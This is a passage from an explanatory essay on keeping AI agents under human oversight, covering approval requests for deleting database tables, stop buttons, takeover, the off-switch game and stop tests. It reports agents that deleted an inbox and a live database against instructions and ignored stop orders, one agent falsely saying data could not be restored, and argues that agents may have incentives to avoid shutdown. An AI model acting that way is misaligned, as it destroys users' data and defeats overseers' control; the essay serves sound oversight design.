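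People read and remember differently from models, so these percentages don't show how an overseer would perform. Still, the results suggest separating the facts an agent has collected from its interpretation of them. Anthropic's classifier also made better decisions without the agent's explanations. An expert in the company's data may need only the dates and names, while someone new to the database may also need the agent's reasoning. Passi and Singh suggest letting people click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, which would serve both readers.

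Where possible, software should also copy facts such as dates directly from the database logs, because an agent that has misread a log will repeat the mistake in its summary.

### A bad and a good request for the 14 tables

The following request is short and polite, and it is almost impossible to judge:

> I've analysed the database and found 14 unused tables that are safe to remove. Shall I go ahead?

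The request doesn't list the tables or define "unused". "Remove" could mean archiving the tables or deleting them forever. By calling them "safe", the agent states as fact what the person is supposed to check. The person must also accept or refuse all 14 together. If they click "Approve", the agent keeps control of the conversation and removes the billing table along with the others.

A better request might look like this:

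> Do you want to permanently delete any of these 13 tables? You asked me to remove unused tables, and I took "unused" to mean not read for a year. The logs go back two years and show no reads of these tables in the past 15 months, but they don't cover the old reporting server, so I can't rule out reads from there. I restored a test copy from the backup this morning. The backup expires in 30 days, and after that nobody can recover the tables. I left out a fourteenth table, which holds old invoices. A billing job read it at 22:00 last night, so I will keep it unless you tell me otherwise. If you don't answer, I will keep all 14 tables.

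Below the message, the software lists all 14 tables, with the most recently read first. For each table, it shows the date of the last read, the job that read it, and the table's owner. No table is selected at the start. The person can select tables to delete, keep them all, or ask a question. If they ask a question, all deletions stay on hold.

This request takes longer to read than the bad one, so it would work poorly for routine actions, but it suits a permanent deletion that comes up once a month. The person can see how the agent interpreted the instruction and, from the gap in the logs, where to check further. Someone who knows that the finance team still uses the old reporting server could stop the deletion immediately.

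The list also gives some protection if the agent misses the billing job and includes all 14 tables in its proposal. The invoices would then appear at the top, beside a read from the previous night.

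## Make sure the person can take control back

Someone who approved a clear, honest request may still notice a mistake after the deletions begin. By then the agent isn't waiting for an answer, so the person has to stop it.

### Why interruptions work between people

A person leads a conversation only while the other party allows it, and an interruption succeeds only if the leader gives way. In one of the pump-building conversations that Walker and Whittaker analysed, an instructor is explaining where an elbow joint goes when the apprentice interrupts to say that the part "doesn't fit tight at all". The instructor says "Okay", and the apprentice tries again. The instructor didn't have to wait, but presumably wanted a working pump as much as the apprentice did.

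The rules for interrupting assume this shared aim, which Walker and Whittaker call the mutual goal. This goal gives the speaker a reason to listen, because the objection helps them too. The rules don't cover a speaker who hears the objection and carries on.

An agent that is told to stop can keep going for several reasons. It may misread the message, for example by taking "Stop, that one's billing" to mean "skip this table and delete the next." It may have lost an earlier instruction to wait. Or it may still have the instruction and disobey it. None of these requires a hostile goal. The overseer can't easily distinguish them, because in every case the agent keeps deleting tables.

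### When both parties lead at once

People sometimes compete to lead a conversation. Yang and Heeman (2007), in *Avoiding and Resolving Initiative Conflicts in Dialogue*, looked for moments when two speakers tried to direct the conversation at the same time and one of them failed. They used recordings of people planning railway shipments and of pairs playing card games without seeing each other.

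| | Railway planning | Card games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the recordings | 45 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Conflicts over the lead | 28 | 103 |
| Average gap between the two speakers' starts | 0.14 seconds | 0.24 seconds |
| Average time they overlapped | 0.33 seconds | 0.43 seconds |
| How often the louder speaker won | About 79% | About 79% |

Most conflicts were accidents, when both people started talking at nearly the same moment. Speakers rarely cut into the middle of an utterance unless something was urgent. In the card games, the computer sometimes told one player to ask the other about a picture before time ran out. With a 10-second limit, 24% of these questions began with a conflict, compared with 14% at 25 seconds and 9% at 40 seconds. These percentages come from only 16 conflicts, but they fit the idea that people interrupt when waiting would do more harm than the conflict.

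Yang and Heeman measured loudness against each speaker's own average. In the longer conflicts, the winner grew louder in the second half of the overlap and the loser didn't. Knowledge also seemed to matter. In the railway conversations, the partner who knew the travel times won 16 of 23 conflicts, perhaps because both speakers expected that partner to have more to contribute.

Those conventions would work badly for an overseer. The agent has read the logs and usually knows more about the tables, so it would win most conflicts decided by knowledge. Typed messages also have no volume, and software may treat capital letters the same as lowercase ones.

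Yang and Heeman hoped to build computers that could compete with a user for the turn to speak when necessary, which could be useful in a spoken assistant with an urgent warning. For actions, a fixed rule is better. The agent should stop whenever the overseer says stop, even if the agent knows more, and raise any objections afterwards. The rule should cover only stopping, because an overseer who says "go" may still lack authority over the table. The rule will sometimes halt good work for no reason, but the unused tables will still be there if the person changes their mind.

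### Three orders that didn't stop an agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected the OpenClaw agent to her email. In a post that Willison reproduced, she said she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox.

Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, in which the software condenses older parts of a session to fit the model's limit on how much text it can take in at once. Yue said the agent lost her original instruction during compaction. It began deleting emails, and she tried to stop it from her phone.

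The OpenClaw code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* helps to explain why she couldn't. Before this change, the software treated a message as an order to abort only if it consisted entirely of the command "/stop" or one of six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". The table compares Yue's messages with the phrases recognised before the change and in version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026, release notes).

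| Time | What Yue typed | Recognised before | Recognised in version 2026.2.24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6:00 PM | "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No | No |
| 6:01 PM | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 PM | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 PM | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

If Yue was running the earlier code, the software passed all four messages to the model as ordinary conversation. The single word "stop" would probably have worked. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told her so. Her last message was emphatic, but because it included the program's name, the software didn't recognize it as a command to stop. The release notes don't name Yue, but the new phrases match three of her messages.

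Yue had to run to the computer that hosted the agent and shut down its processes. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent wiped her inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it reportedly tried to delete her emails. Yue called it a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). That seems too harsh, since few people would expect "stop openclaw" to fail when "stop" works.

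Each of Yue's three orders is a command under the 1988 rules, so a log of conversational control would show her in charge from 6:01 at the latest, even though the agent kept deleting.

An instruction can also fail even when it hasn't been lost. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database, which held information on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. These were standing instructions rather than a stop typed while the agent was working, but they evidently didn't remove its ability to change the live data.

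When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked. That is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive announced an automatic separation between test and live databases, better recovery tools and a mode for planning without making changes. Separating the databases is the most useful of these for stopping an agent, because it works even if the agent ignores instructions.

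### Make the stop act on the software

When a person types a message to a working agent, the software has to receive it, decide when to deliver it, and add it to the text that the model reads. The model then has to understand the message and choose a different action. A stop request sent this way can fail at any of these steps, and the agent may complete more deletions before the request arrives.

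OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* describes four ways to handle a message that arrives while the agent is working. By default, the model receives the message the next time the software calls it (the next "model boundary"). Two other settings hold messages until the current run has finished, so an instruction like "not the billing table" could arrive after the agent had deleted the table. Under the fourth setting, any new message aborts the run and starts a new one. This is the safest setting for stopping a job, but a harmless question would also stop it.

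The software acts on the recognised phrases directly, without going through the model. But the list can never include everything a frightened person might type. The current list omits "Stop deleting my emails" and even "wait", which was one of the original six words. If the software instead matched any message containing "stop", then "Don't stop until you've checked all 14" would halt the work. A button avoids both mistakes because it has only one meaning.

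Pressing the button should set a marker that the software checks before every model call and tool call. The model could still write a command to delete a table, but the software wouldn't execute it. The software should store the marker outside the conversation, where compaction can't remove it, and only a person should be able to clear it.

Even this doesn't stop everything an agent has started. OpenClaw's stop command ends the current run, clears waiting messages and stops any helper agents the run created. For programs the agent left running in the background, OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to end them, so the person again depends on the cooperation of the agent they were trying to stop. The table below lists the possible stops for the database case and what each could miss.

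| What the person does | What it halts | What may continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Types a message to the model | The agent's next action, if the model complies | The current tool call, and everything else if the model misreads the message |
| Presses a stop button in the agent software | New model calls and tool calls | Background programs and commands that the database has already accepted |
| Shuts down the agent's computer | Every program on that computer | Commands that the database has already accepted |
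| Withdraws the agent's access to the database | New commands from the agent's account | Connections that are already open, unless someone closes them too |

A good stop button would do several of these together. It also has to be where the overseer is. Yue had the right to stop her agent and a working way to do it, but for several minutes she was in a different room from the stop control.

### Stop the agent or take over its work

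After an agent is stopped, someone has to deal with the half-finished task. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and distinguished interruption, which lets a person pause or stop the agent at any point, from takeover. Takeover lets the person work directly in the agent's environment, for example by using its web browser, or carry out steps of its plan.

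An overseer may need to interrupt an agent without taking over its work, or the reverse. The night operator can interrupt the deletions without knowing how to repair the database. A specialist may want to correct one table while the agent keeps searching the logs. Software with only a stop button doesn't let the specialist do this, and software with only a takeover option makes the operator responsible for work they don't understand.

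Feng and colleagues suggest that regulators require such controls so that developers can't remove them for convenience or under market pressure. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already covers a stop button for high-risk systems. But a regulator who checked only that the button existed would miss the harder problem of what happens to actions already under way. Feng and colleagues raise the open design question of whether the agent should abort immediately or finish its current step.

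The right choice depends on which leaves the system in a better state. Here is how it might work for the database:

| What the agent is doing | What "stop" should do | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searching the logs | Abort immediately | Nothing to repair |
| Copying a table to the archive | Abort and discard the partial copy | The original table |
| Deleting a table in a way the database can still cancel | Abort and cancel the deletion | The original table |
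| Emailing 200 customers, with 80 emails sent | Send no more | A list of the 80 who received one |
| Restoring the billing table from a backup | Finish this table, then stop | A complete billing table |

The last row is an exception to stopping immediately, because a half-restored table isn't a safe state. A developer should choose such exceptions beforehand and limit how long they can take. If the agent could decide that a step was too important to abort, it could keep working by calling every step important. The person also needs a second stop that interrupts even these exceptions, in case the restoration itself is the mistake.

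Many databases can treat a group of changes as a single transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent deletes all 14 tables in one transaction and the person stops it after the sixth, the database can cancel the whole group. If the agent deletes each table separately, someone has to restore the first six from a backup. Using a single transaction may, however, hold up other work on those tables.

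Restoring data is a new action, and a person who says only "stop" hasn't asked for it. Someone may have saved new records since the deletion, and a careless restoration could overwrite them. The agent should therefore stay stopped and let the person choose whether to restore the data. The software should show which backups exist, because Lemkin's agent was wrong about that.

During a takeover, the software should block the agent from making changes. Otherwise the agent, still following its old plan, might delete the billing table again after the person restores it. The pilots' rule that only one person has the controls at any moment also applies here, but software can enforce it by suspending the agent's write access.

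### Give control back after an interruption

In conversation, control often returns to the interrupted speaker with very little formality. In one of the radio conversations, a caller is describing a mortgage when the other speaker asks for a figure. The caller gives it, the other speaker says "go ahead", and the caller continues the description. Walker and Whittaker treated such interruptions as nested inside the earlier discussion, which remained open.

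The speakers' pronouns show the same thing. In stretches of conversation that began with an interruption, 7 of the 34 third-person pronouns referred to something from before it, compared with only 1 of 106 in stretches that began with an abdication. People keep the earlier topic in mind through an interruption and can carry on with it afterward.

An agent shouldn't simply resume its plan after a person stops it. The plan may be the reason the person stopped it, and the person may have changed the database since then. For example, if the overseer restores the billing table and types "OK, go ahead", an agent that resumes at step seven is still following a plan that includes deleting that table.

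Feng and colleagues say follow-up procedures are needed after a takeover but don't specify them. In a workable procedure, the person would first say which part of the job they are giving back. The software would then list the changes made during the takeover, and the agent would reread the affected tables and present a new plan. Approvals from before the stop should lapse, because the person gave them for a situation that no longer exists.

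All this would be excessive if nobody changed anything during the pause. If the overseer only wanted to read a list before letting the search continue, one click to resume is enough.

### Corrections need a different test from stops

Often the person wants to change the work, not end it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle such changes with InterruptBench, a benchmark built from 165 tasks on websites such as a forum, a map and an online shop. While the agent was working, a simulated user added a missing requirement, corrected an error or withdrew a detail.

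The researchers ran each incomplete or mistaken request to the end. They then replayed the same actions up to a chosen point, usually 60% of the way through, and inserted the user's message. The agent had to satisfy the final version of the request.

When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, compared with 13% without it. The other five models completed between 22% and 44%. Most successes came within about ten actions of the interruption, and allowing more actions helped little. When the message corrected an error, most models almost never succeeded without it, so nearly all their successes depended on using the correction.

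When agents failed a task both with and without an added requirement, they mostly took more actions with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 2.5 more on average. In the four tasks where it succeeded without the requirement but failed with it, it took about 22 more actions. Extra clicks on a test website do no harm, but a confused database agent might use those actions to delete data. After a correction, the agent should show its revised plan before making any further permanent changes.

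The results don't show how reliably agents stop, because none of the messages told them to stop. The interruptions also left the agent's earlier work valid, whereas an overseer might interrupt after noticing that six deletions were wrong. Some failures must come from the difficulty of the tasks, since an agent could fail even if it had the full request and wasn't interrupted. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may adapt better.

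A correction such as "keep anything the auditors might want" has to go through the model because it needs interpretation, but a stop does not. If a person wants to make a correction while deletions are running, they should be able to stop the software first and explain the correction afterwards.

### When an agent has reason to defer

An overseer who isn't watching won't press a stop button, so it would help if the agent itself had a reason to hand over the decision. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) studied this mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game*.

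In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The robot and the person have the same goal, but the robot is uncertain whether the action will benefit the person. Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| What the agent does | Calculation | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
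| Acts without asking | (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −20) | −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to a person who always judges correctly | (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) | 6 |
| Defers to a person who approves 97% of everything | 0.97 × −2 | −1.94 |

Deferring to the perfect judge is best because the judge lets good actions through and stops bad ones. If U is the action's value, deferring is worth the average of max(U, 0). This is at least the value of either acting or switching off, so the agent has no reason to disable the switch.

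The person in the last row approves good and bad actions alike, so asking them adds almost nothing, and the agent would do better to switch itself off than to ask. If the action were good with probability 0.8, acting would be worth 4 and asking this person only 3.88, so the agent would do better to act without asking.

In the original example, deferring is worthwhile only if a person who approves 97% of good actions also refuses more than about 27% of bad ones. At the 13.6% refusal rate from Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, deferring is worth about −1.09. Requests that help people catch more mistakes would therefore give the agent a stronger reason to ask, as well as preventing harm directly.

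### Objections to relying on that reason

The most immediate difficulty is an agent that is confident and wrong. Suppose it estimates a 99.9% chance that a deletion is good and values acting at 9.97. If the overseer refuses every bad deletion but also 1% of the good ones, the agent values deferring at only 9.89. It would act without asking, even if it was about to delete the billing table and this overseer would have stopped it.

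Ryan Carey made a more general version of this argument in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), showing that errors in how programmers specify an agent's goals can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Building agents with more realistic uncertainty would help, but the safeguard would then depend on getting a large and complicated model right. Carey suggested looking for agents that obey under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified component works correctly, and a software stop is much closer to this.

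An agent may also know something the overseer doesn't. In the example, suppose the agent has established that the deletion is good, but the person still sees a 40% chance of disaster. A sensible person would refuse, so asking is worth 0 and acting is worth 10. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues found that in this kind of situation an agent can have reason to avoid being switched off, even when the person is rational and shares its goal.

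An agent can seek the person's approval by presenting its evidence. This works when the person can check the evidence, such as the date a table was last used, but less well when they would have to take the agent's word for it. Refusing is still reasonable in that case, because the person can't tell an agent that knows better from one that is mistaken.

Others object that obedience wastes a capable agent's abilities. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017) that when people make mistakes, a robot that infers what they really want can do better than one that follows their literal orders. This is a good argument against following every order literally, but a weaker one against obeying an order to stop, because a mistaken stop in the example loses a benefit of 10, while ignoring a correct one causes a loss of 20. When the stopped action is a deletion,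 the person can also usually reverse a mistaken stop the next day.

The most serious objection is to the game's assumption of a shared goal, which Walker and Whittaker also made. Suppose training has given the agent a preference for finishing tasks, worth 25 to it whether or not the result is good. A good deletion is now worth 35 to the agent and a bad one 5. Acting is worth (0.6 × 35) + (0.4 × 5) = 23, while deferring to a perfect judge is worth only 0.6 × 35 = 21. The agent now does better without the person's veto, because it gains even from a bad deletion.

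Nobody can read such a number off a language model, and current agents don't explicitly do this calculation before each action. In the example, though, any preference for finishing worth more than 20 is enough to reverse the result, even without hostility towards the person. Developers can try to train that preference away, but they can't be certain they have succeeded, so the agent should not have permission to change the software that stops it.

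## Measure who held control and test the rules

A developer who has written handoff rules and built a stop button still has to test whether they work. Logs of finished jobs show who led the conversation and how often the lead changed. They seldom show how the agent behaves when a table turns out to matter or when the overseer has gone home. Those situations are uncommon, so the developer has to create them on purpose.

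### Measures of control from 1990

Walker and Whittaker measured how many turns passed between control shifts, what share of the turns each party controlled, and how the shifts divided into abdications, repetitions or summaries, and interruptions. Some of their conversations were advice sessions about money or software faults. In the others, an instructor guided an apprentice through building a water pump, by telephone or keyboard.

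| | Financial advice | Software support | Pump, by telephone | Pump, by keyboard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Turns | 474 | 450 | 714 | 224 |
| Average turns between shifts | 7.49 | 8.03 | 15.68 | 11.27 |
| Turns the expert controlled | 60% | 51% | 91% | 91% |
| Shifts by abdication | 38% | 38% | 45% | 28% |
| Shifts by repetition or summary | 23% | 27% | 7% | 6% |
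| Shifts by interruption | 38% | 36% | 48% | 67% |

In the advice calls, the expert knew the subject and the client knew the problem, so they shared control fairly evenly. In the pump conversations, both parties assumed at the start that the instructor knew everything necessary. Walker and Whittaker had expected the instructor to keep control throughout and were surprised to find that it shifted.

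Interruptions explain many of those shifts. Apprentices made 73% of the interruptions in the pump conversations, while clients made 29% in the advice calls. Some apprentices interrupted to report that the pump no longer matched what the instructor believed. Instructors rarely summarized because they saw no reason to expect a contribution, so an apprentice with something to report had to interrupt.

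The keyboard figure of 67% needs some caution because it is based on few shifts. At one shift every 11.27 turns, the 224 turns contain only about 20 shifts, so 67% is roughly 13 interruptions.

### The agent as apprentice and as expert

An agent tidying a database resembles the apprentice because it sees the state of the work first. The overseer knows what the company wants but hasn't read the logs. Trinh and colleagues found that even the agent discovers most gaps in its instructions only by exploring the database. If the comparison holds, a healthy log would look like the pump conversations, with the person controlling most turns and the agent interrupting whenever something doesn't fit. If an agent never interrupted in months of such work, it probably missed something.

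But the agent usually writes the plan too, which was the instructor's job. How the work is divided depends on the task. *Collaborative Gym* includes 150 sessions in which 99 people worked with an agent. In data analysis, the agent wrote, ran and interpreted most of the code, while people mainly contributed new questions. When writing the related-work section of a research paper, people often had strong views about how to organise it and gave instructions step by step. Participants rated the collaboration 4.06 out of 5 for data analysis and 3.06 for writing the related-work section.

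When an agent both plans the work and carries it out, no separate apprentice can report a problem, such as an elbow joint that doesn't fit. The overseer can interrupt only about what the agent reports.

### The measures applied to an agent's log

The log below is invented and uses the 1988 rules, with Strayer and Heeman's interpretation of answers. The agent searches the logs between turns 3 and 4 and deletes five tables between turns 7 and 8.

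| Turn | Message | Type | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Person: "Remove the unused tables." | Command | Person |
| 2 | Agent: "Does that mean unread for a year?" | Question after a command | Person |
| 3 | Person: "Yes." | Answer | Person |
| 4 | Agent: "I found 14, but a billing job still reads one." | Assertion | Agent |
| 5 | Person: "OK." | Prompt | Agent |
| 6 | Agent: "May I delete the other 13?" | Question | Agent |
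| 7 | Person: "Yes." | Answer | Agent |
| 8 | Agent: "Five are gone so far." | Assertion | Agent |
| 9 | Person: "Stop." | Command | Person |
| 10 | Agent: "OK." | Prompt | Person |
| 11 | Person: "Was the price list one of them?" | Question | Person |
| 12 | Agent: "Yes." | Answer | Person |
| 13 | Person: "Right." | Prompt | Person, who then gives it up |
| 14 | Agent: "Shall I restore it?" | Question | Agent |
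| 15 | Person: "Yes." | Answer | Agent |

The person controls 8 of the 15 turns (53%) and the agent controls 7 (47%). Control shifts three times, or once every five turns on average. The agent interrupts at turn 4, the person interrupts at turn 9, and the person abdicates at turn 13, so two of the three shifts are interruptions.

By these figures, the person and the agent share control about as evenly as the expert and client did in the support calls. But every type in the table and every measure would stay the same if the agent had written "I've found 14 unused tables" at turn 4 and asked to delete them all at turn 6, even though the person would then have approved deleting the billing table. The measures would also be the same if the software had ignored "Stop" and deleted the remaining eight tables during turns 10 to 12.

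A developer should record each action alongside the conversation, including the permission it relied on and when it took effect. Measures of who held control are useful for comparing similar jobs over time. If an overseer who used to interrupt every few jobs stops doing so, somebody should check whether the agent has improved or the overseer has stopped watching.

Current evaluations of agents mostly use simpler numbers. *Collaborative Gym* reports initiative entropy, which measures how evenly the parties share the initiative. For two parties, the formula is

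H = −p₁ log₂ p₁ − p₂ log₂ p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are each party's share of the utterances that show initiative. The result is 1 for an even split and 0 if one party shows all the initiative. In the invented log, the person shows initiative in three turns (1, 9 and 11) and the agent in five (2, 4, 6, 8 and 14), which gives 0.95. If the person had shown it five times and the agent three, the result would still be 0.95, so the number can't reveal which of them was leading.

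*CowPilot* (2025), a system in which people and agents share tasks on websites, counts the steps each party takes and how often the person pauses the agent to act themselves. The person in the invented log stopped the agent but never touched the database, so the count of pauses would be zero. *HAS-Bench* (2026) reports the share of steps that people take and a rescue rate, the share of tasks that the agent fails alone but completes with a person's participation. The rescue rate is the most informative of these measures for oversight because it measures whether the person's participation made a difference.

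### Predict who will lead next

Chu-Carroll and Brown tried to predict who would lead the next turn based on what had just happened. They identified eight types of cue in the railway conversations.

| Cue | Example | Who should lead next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit request | "Any suggestions?" or "Let me handle this one" | The listener for the first, the speaker for the second |
| Silence | A noticeable pause at the end of an utterance | The listener |
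| Nothing new | "Yeah", or a repetition | The listener |
| Question | "How far is it from Bath to Corning?" | The speaker, or the listener if the question asks them to assess a plan |
| Fulfilled obligation | The speaker finishes answering an earlier request | The listener |
| Invalid proposal or belief | A plan to make orange juice without first collecting oranges | The listener |
| Suboptimal proposal | Asking about Friday flights when another airline has seats on Thursday | The listener |
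| Ambiguity | "Take one of the engines from Corning" | The listener |

Software can find most of the first five from the conversation alone, but the last three depend on what the listener knows. A reader of the transcript can't tell that a plan is invalid without knowing where the oranges are. Similarly, an overseer reading the agent's messages can't tell that a billing job uses a table unless somebody has checked.

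The model tracks the evidence for each party and updates it with the Dempster-Shafer rule that MIMIC later used. Suppose 0.6 of the evidence favors the agent and 0.4 favors the person. A new cue assigns 0.35 to the person and leaves 0.65 undecided. The person's value stays at 0.4, and the agent's falls to 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.506 for the person and 0.494 for the agent, so the lead passes to the person.

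The model learned how much weight to give each cue. Every cue started with no effect. When the model predicted the wrong leader, it moved some of the cue's undecided weight to the party who had led. An increment of 0.35 worked best. If a cue had a record of correct predictions, its weight could stay the same after an occasional wrong one. Chu-Carroll and Brown trained the model on seven of eight groups of conversations and tested it on the remaining one, rotating through all eight.

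The trained model predicted the task leader correctly in 99.1% of the 1,042 turns, compared with 96.8% for always predicting that the current leader would continue. For the conversational lead, the model was correct in 87.8% of turns, compared with 74.9% for always predicting no change. It also improved predictions of the conversational lead in four other collections, by 8 to 11 percentage points. In the map exercise, the task lead never shifted, so always predicting no change was 100% accurate.

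The 99.1% is much less impressive given how rarely the task lead shifted. Always predicting no change is wrong only when the lead shifts, and it made 33 errors, so there were only about 33 shifts. When a proposal was invalid, suboptimal or ambiguous, the model missed 6 of the 11 real shifts in the task lead and predicted an unnecessary shift in 1 of the 16 other cases. These numbers are small, but they come from the situations in which someone most needs to step in.

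The model missed only 7 of 193 shifts in the conversational lead after a prompt (an empty reply such as "OK"), but it missed 21 of 59 after an invalid, suboptimal or ambiguous proposal. A program monitoring an agent's conversation would probably also identify an empty "OK" easily but often fail to notice that the plan was wrong.

### Check that people agree on the labels

All these results depend on people's judgements about who was leading. Three people labelled about a tenth of the railway conversations, and Chu-Carroll and Brown measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by chance:

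κ = (P(A) − P(E)) ÷ (1 − P(E))

P(A) is how often the labellers agree, and P(E) is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Carletta's *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* shows why the correction matters. If two people each choose the first of two labels 95% of the time without reading the conversation, they will agree in 90.5% of cases (0.95² + 0.05²). Labellers who agree 95% of the time would then have a kappa of only 0.47, compared with 0.90 if both labels were equally common. Carletta reports that researchers who analyse texts generally regard values above 0.8 as reliable and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as good enough for tentative conclusions.

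The railway labellers reached a kappa of 0.69 for who led the conversation but only 0.57 for who led the task. Chu-Carroll and Brown warned that kappa is a poor guide to agreement when one label is much more common than the other. The manager led the task in 96% of all turns. If the labelled sample had the same proportions, the labellers would agree on about 92% of turns by chance, and a kappa of 0.57 would mean that they agreed on about 97%.

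That sounds better, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) describes a dispute over this effect. Some statisticians think kappa calculates chance agreement wrongly, while others reply that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when nearly all the cases are alike. The railway sample contained few turns in which the system led the task, so the labellers had few chances to show they could recognise one. They also disagreed on about 3% of turns, more than the 2.3 points by which the cues improved the predictions.

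People disagree about when an agent should ask, too. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) had three computer science students judge 156 short scenarios involving actions such as deleting a file or changing a calendar. They were unanimous on 79. Their agreement on whether the agent should act at all was 0.543 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. A developer should therefore settle the right answer to each test case before testing, with someone who has authority over the action. The developer should also include enough cases requiring a person's involvement to allow a proper check of the labels.

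### Count missed and needless handoffs separately

Most of an agent's decisions are routine, so a dangerous rule can still score high on accuracy. Suppose 10 of 1,000 decisions need a person. Under one rule, the agent never hands a decision back. Under another, it hands back nine of the ten and 50 that didn't need a person. The last row uses the earlier illustrative losses of 99.9 for a wrong deletion and 0.1 for a needless question, and assumes that every missed handoff leads to a wrong deletion.

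| | Never hands back | Hands back 59 decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed handoffs | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Needless handoffs | 0 of 990 | 50 of 990 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| Total loss | 999 | 104.9 |

The rule with the higher accuracy does almost ten times as much damage.

Pochampally counted the two kinds of error separately for ten models. When most of the students thought the agent should act, the models held back in 19% to 29% of cases. When most thought it shouldn't, the models acted anyway in 20% to 59% of cases, so the models differed mainly in how often they missed a reason to ask.

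A rule can often agree with people yet fail to respond when an important feature of a scenario changes. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a rule that mostly checked for risky words and phrases that signal missing information. It agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But when Pochampally changed one important feature of a scenario, such as whether someone could undo the action, the rule's decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs. The models responded as intended in 46% to 71% of the pairs.

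### Plant cases that need a person

A developer can use the same method on a copy of the database. In one version, a billing job reads one of the 14 tables every night. In the other, the job reads a new table instead, and everything else is the same. The agent should report the job in the first version and propose all 14 tables in the second. Other pairs could change whether a backup exists or whether the person asked for deletion or only for a list.

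Changing only one thing is hard. Pochampally found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility also differed in some other way. Removing a backup, for example, might also leave an error in the logs that prompts the agent to ask.

The agent has to do the task itself in these tests, because its judgement of a proposed action is a poor guide to how it will act. Every model Pochampally tested asked the user less often when acting than when judging someone else's proposal. One model's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two tests differed in several ways, so the results don't show why the models asked less when acting.

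The developer should also make sure that each planted problem requires a question. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models almost never passed it without asking and at least one model passed close to 90% of the time when it had all the information. Without both conditions, an agent could pass by guessing or fail because the work was too difficult.

A test should continue after the agent asks a question. Pochampally answered every question with a standard approval. The agent then carried out the action in 97.5% of cases where it had asked for simple permission, but in only 65% of cases where it had offered an alternative. If the agent asks, "Shall I delete these tables or archive them?", the tester should reply "yes" and check that the tables are still there.

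The developer can use the same planted cases to test the overseer. As Anthropic's research vendor did, the developer can occasionally replace a routine request with one the overseer should refuse, provided that approving it has no effect.

### Leave requests unanswered

Another set of tests checks what happens when nobody replies. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 design decisions for a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and to people, and suggests a test for each. Joshi could observe how five harnesses handled a missing reply, and four of them waited for approval with no time limit. Testers can run the software on a simulated clock to avoid long waits.

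For the database, the tester would move the clock past each step in the plan for unanswered requests. At the end, all the tables should still exist, the reminder should have gone out once, and the deputy should have received the request. The tester should then approve the expired request and check that nothing happens.

Joshi also recommends starting some jobs with nobody present, for example from a schedule, to check that the harness doesn't treat them as supervised. Under Joshi's rule, a job that no person started should immediately refuse anything that needs approval and record that nobody was there. This is stricter than keeping the request open until morning, but both approaches keep the table from being deleted.

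Restarting the software while a request is open can reveal another fault. Joshi describes a program that answered "cancel" to its own request as it shut down, and the answer then looked like a person's refusal. With this fault, the billing table would be safe, but the agent might report that the head of billing had decided to keep it.

The tester has to check the database itself. *RECEIPT* (2026), a study of commands that don't return as agents expect, points out that a slow program and an unanswered question can both end in a timeout. A command can also return a success code without doing what the agent asked. A test that checked only return codes could pass an agent that had deleted a table, or fail one that had correctly waited.

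### Run stop drills

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested whether agents would stop when told to. Each agent was running a harmless, multi-step check of a server's health. After its first or second command, it received an order to halt, either in that command's output or as a message in the conversation.

Munirathinam recorded separately whether the agent stopped, whether it mentioned the order to stop, and how many more commands it ran. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini didn't stop in any of 40 trials and ran about 2.5 more commands on average. They mentioned the order in all 20 trials where it arrived as a message, but never when it arrived in the output. A tester who looked only for an acknowledgement would have passed them in all 20 of those trials. On the same task, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time.

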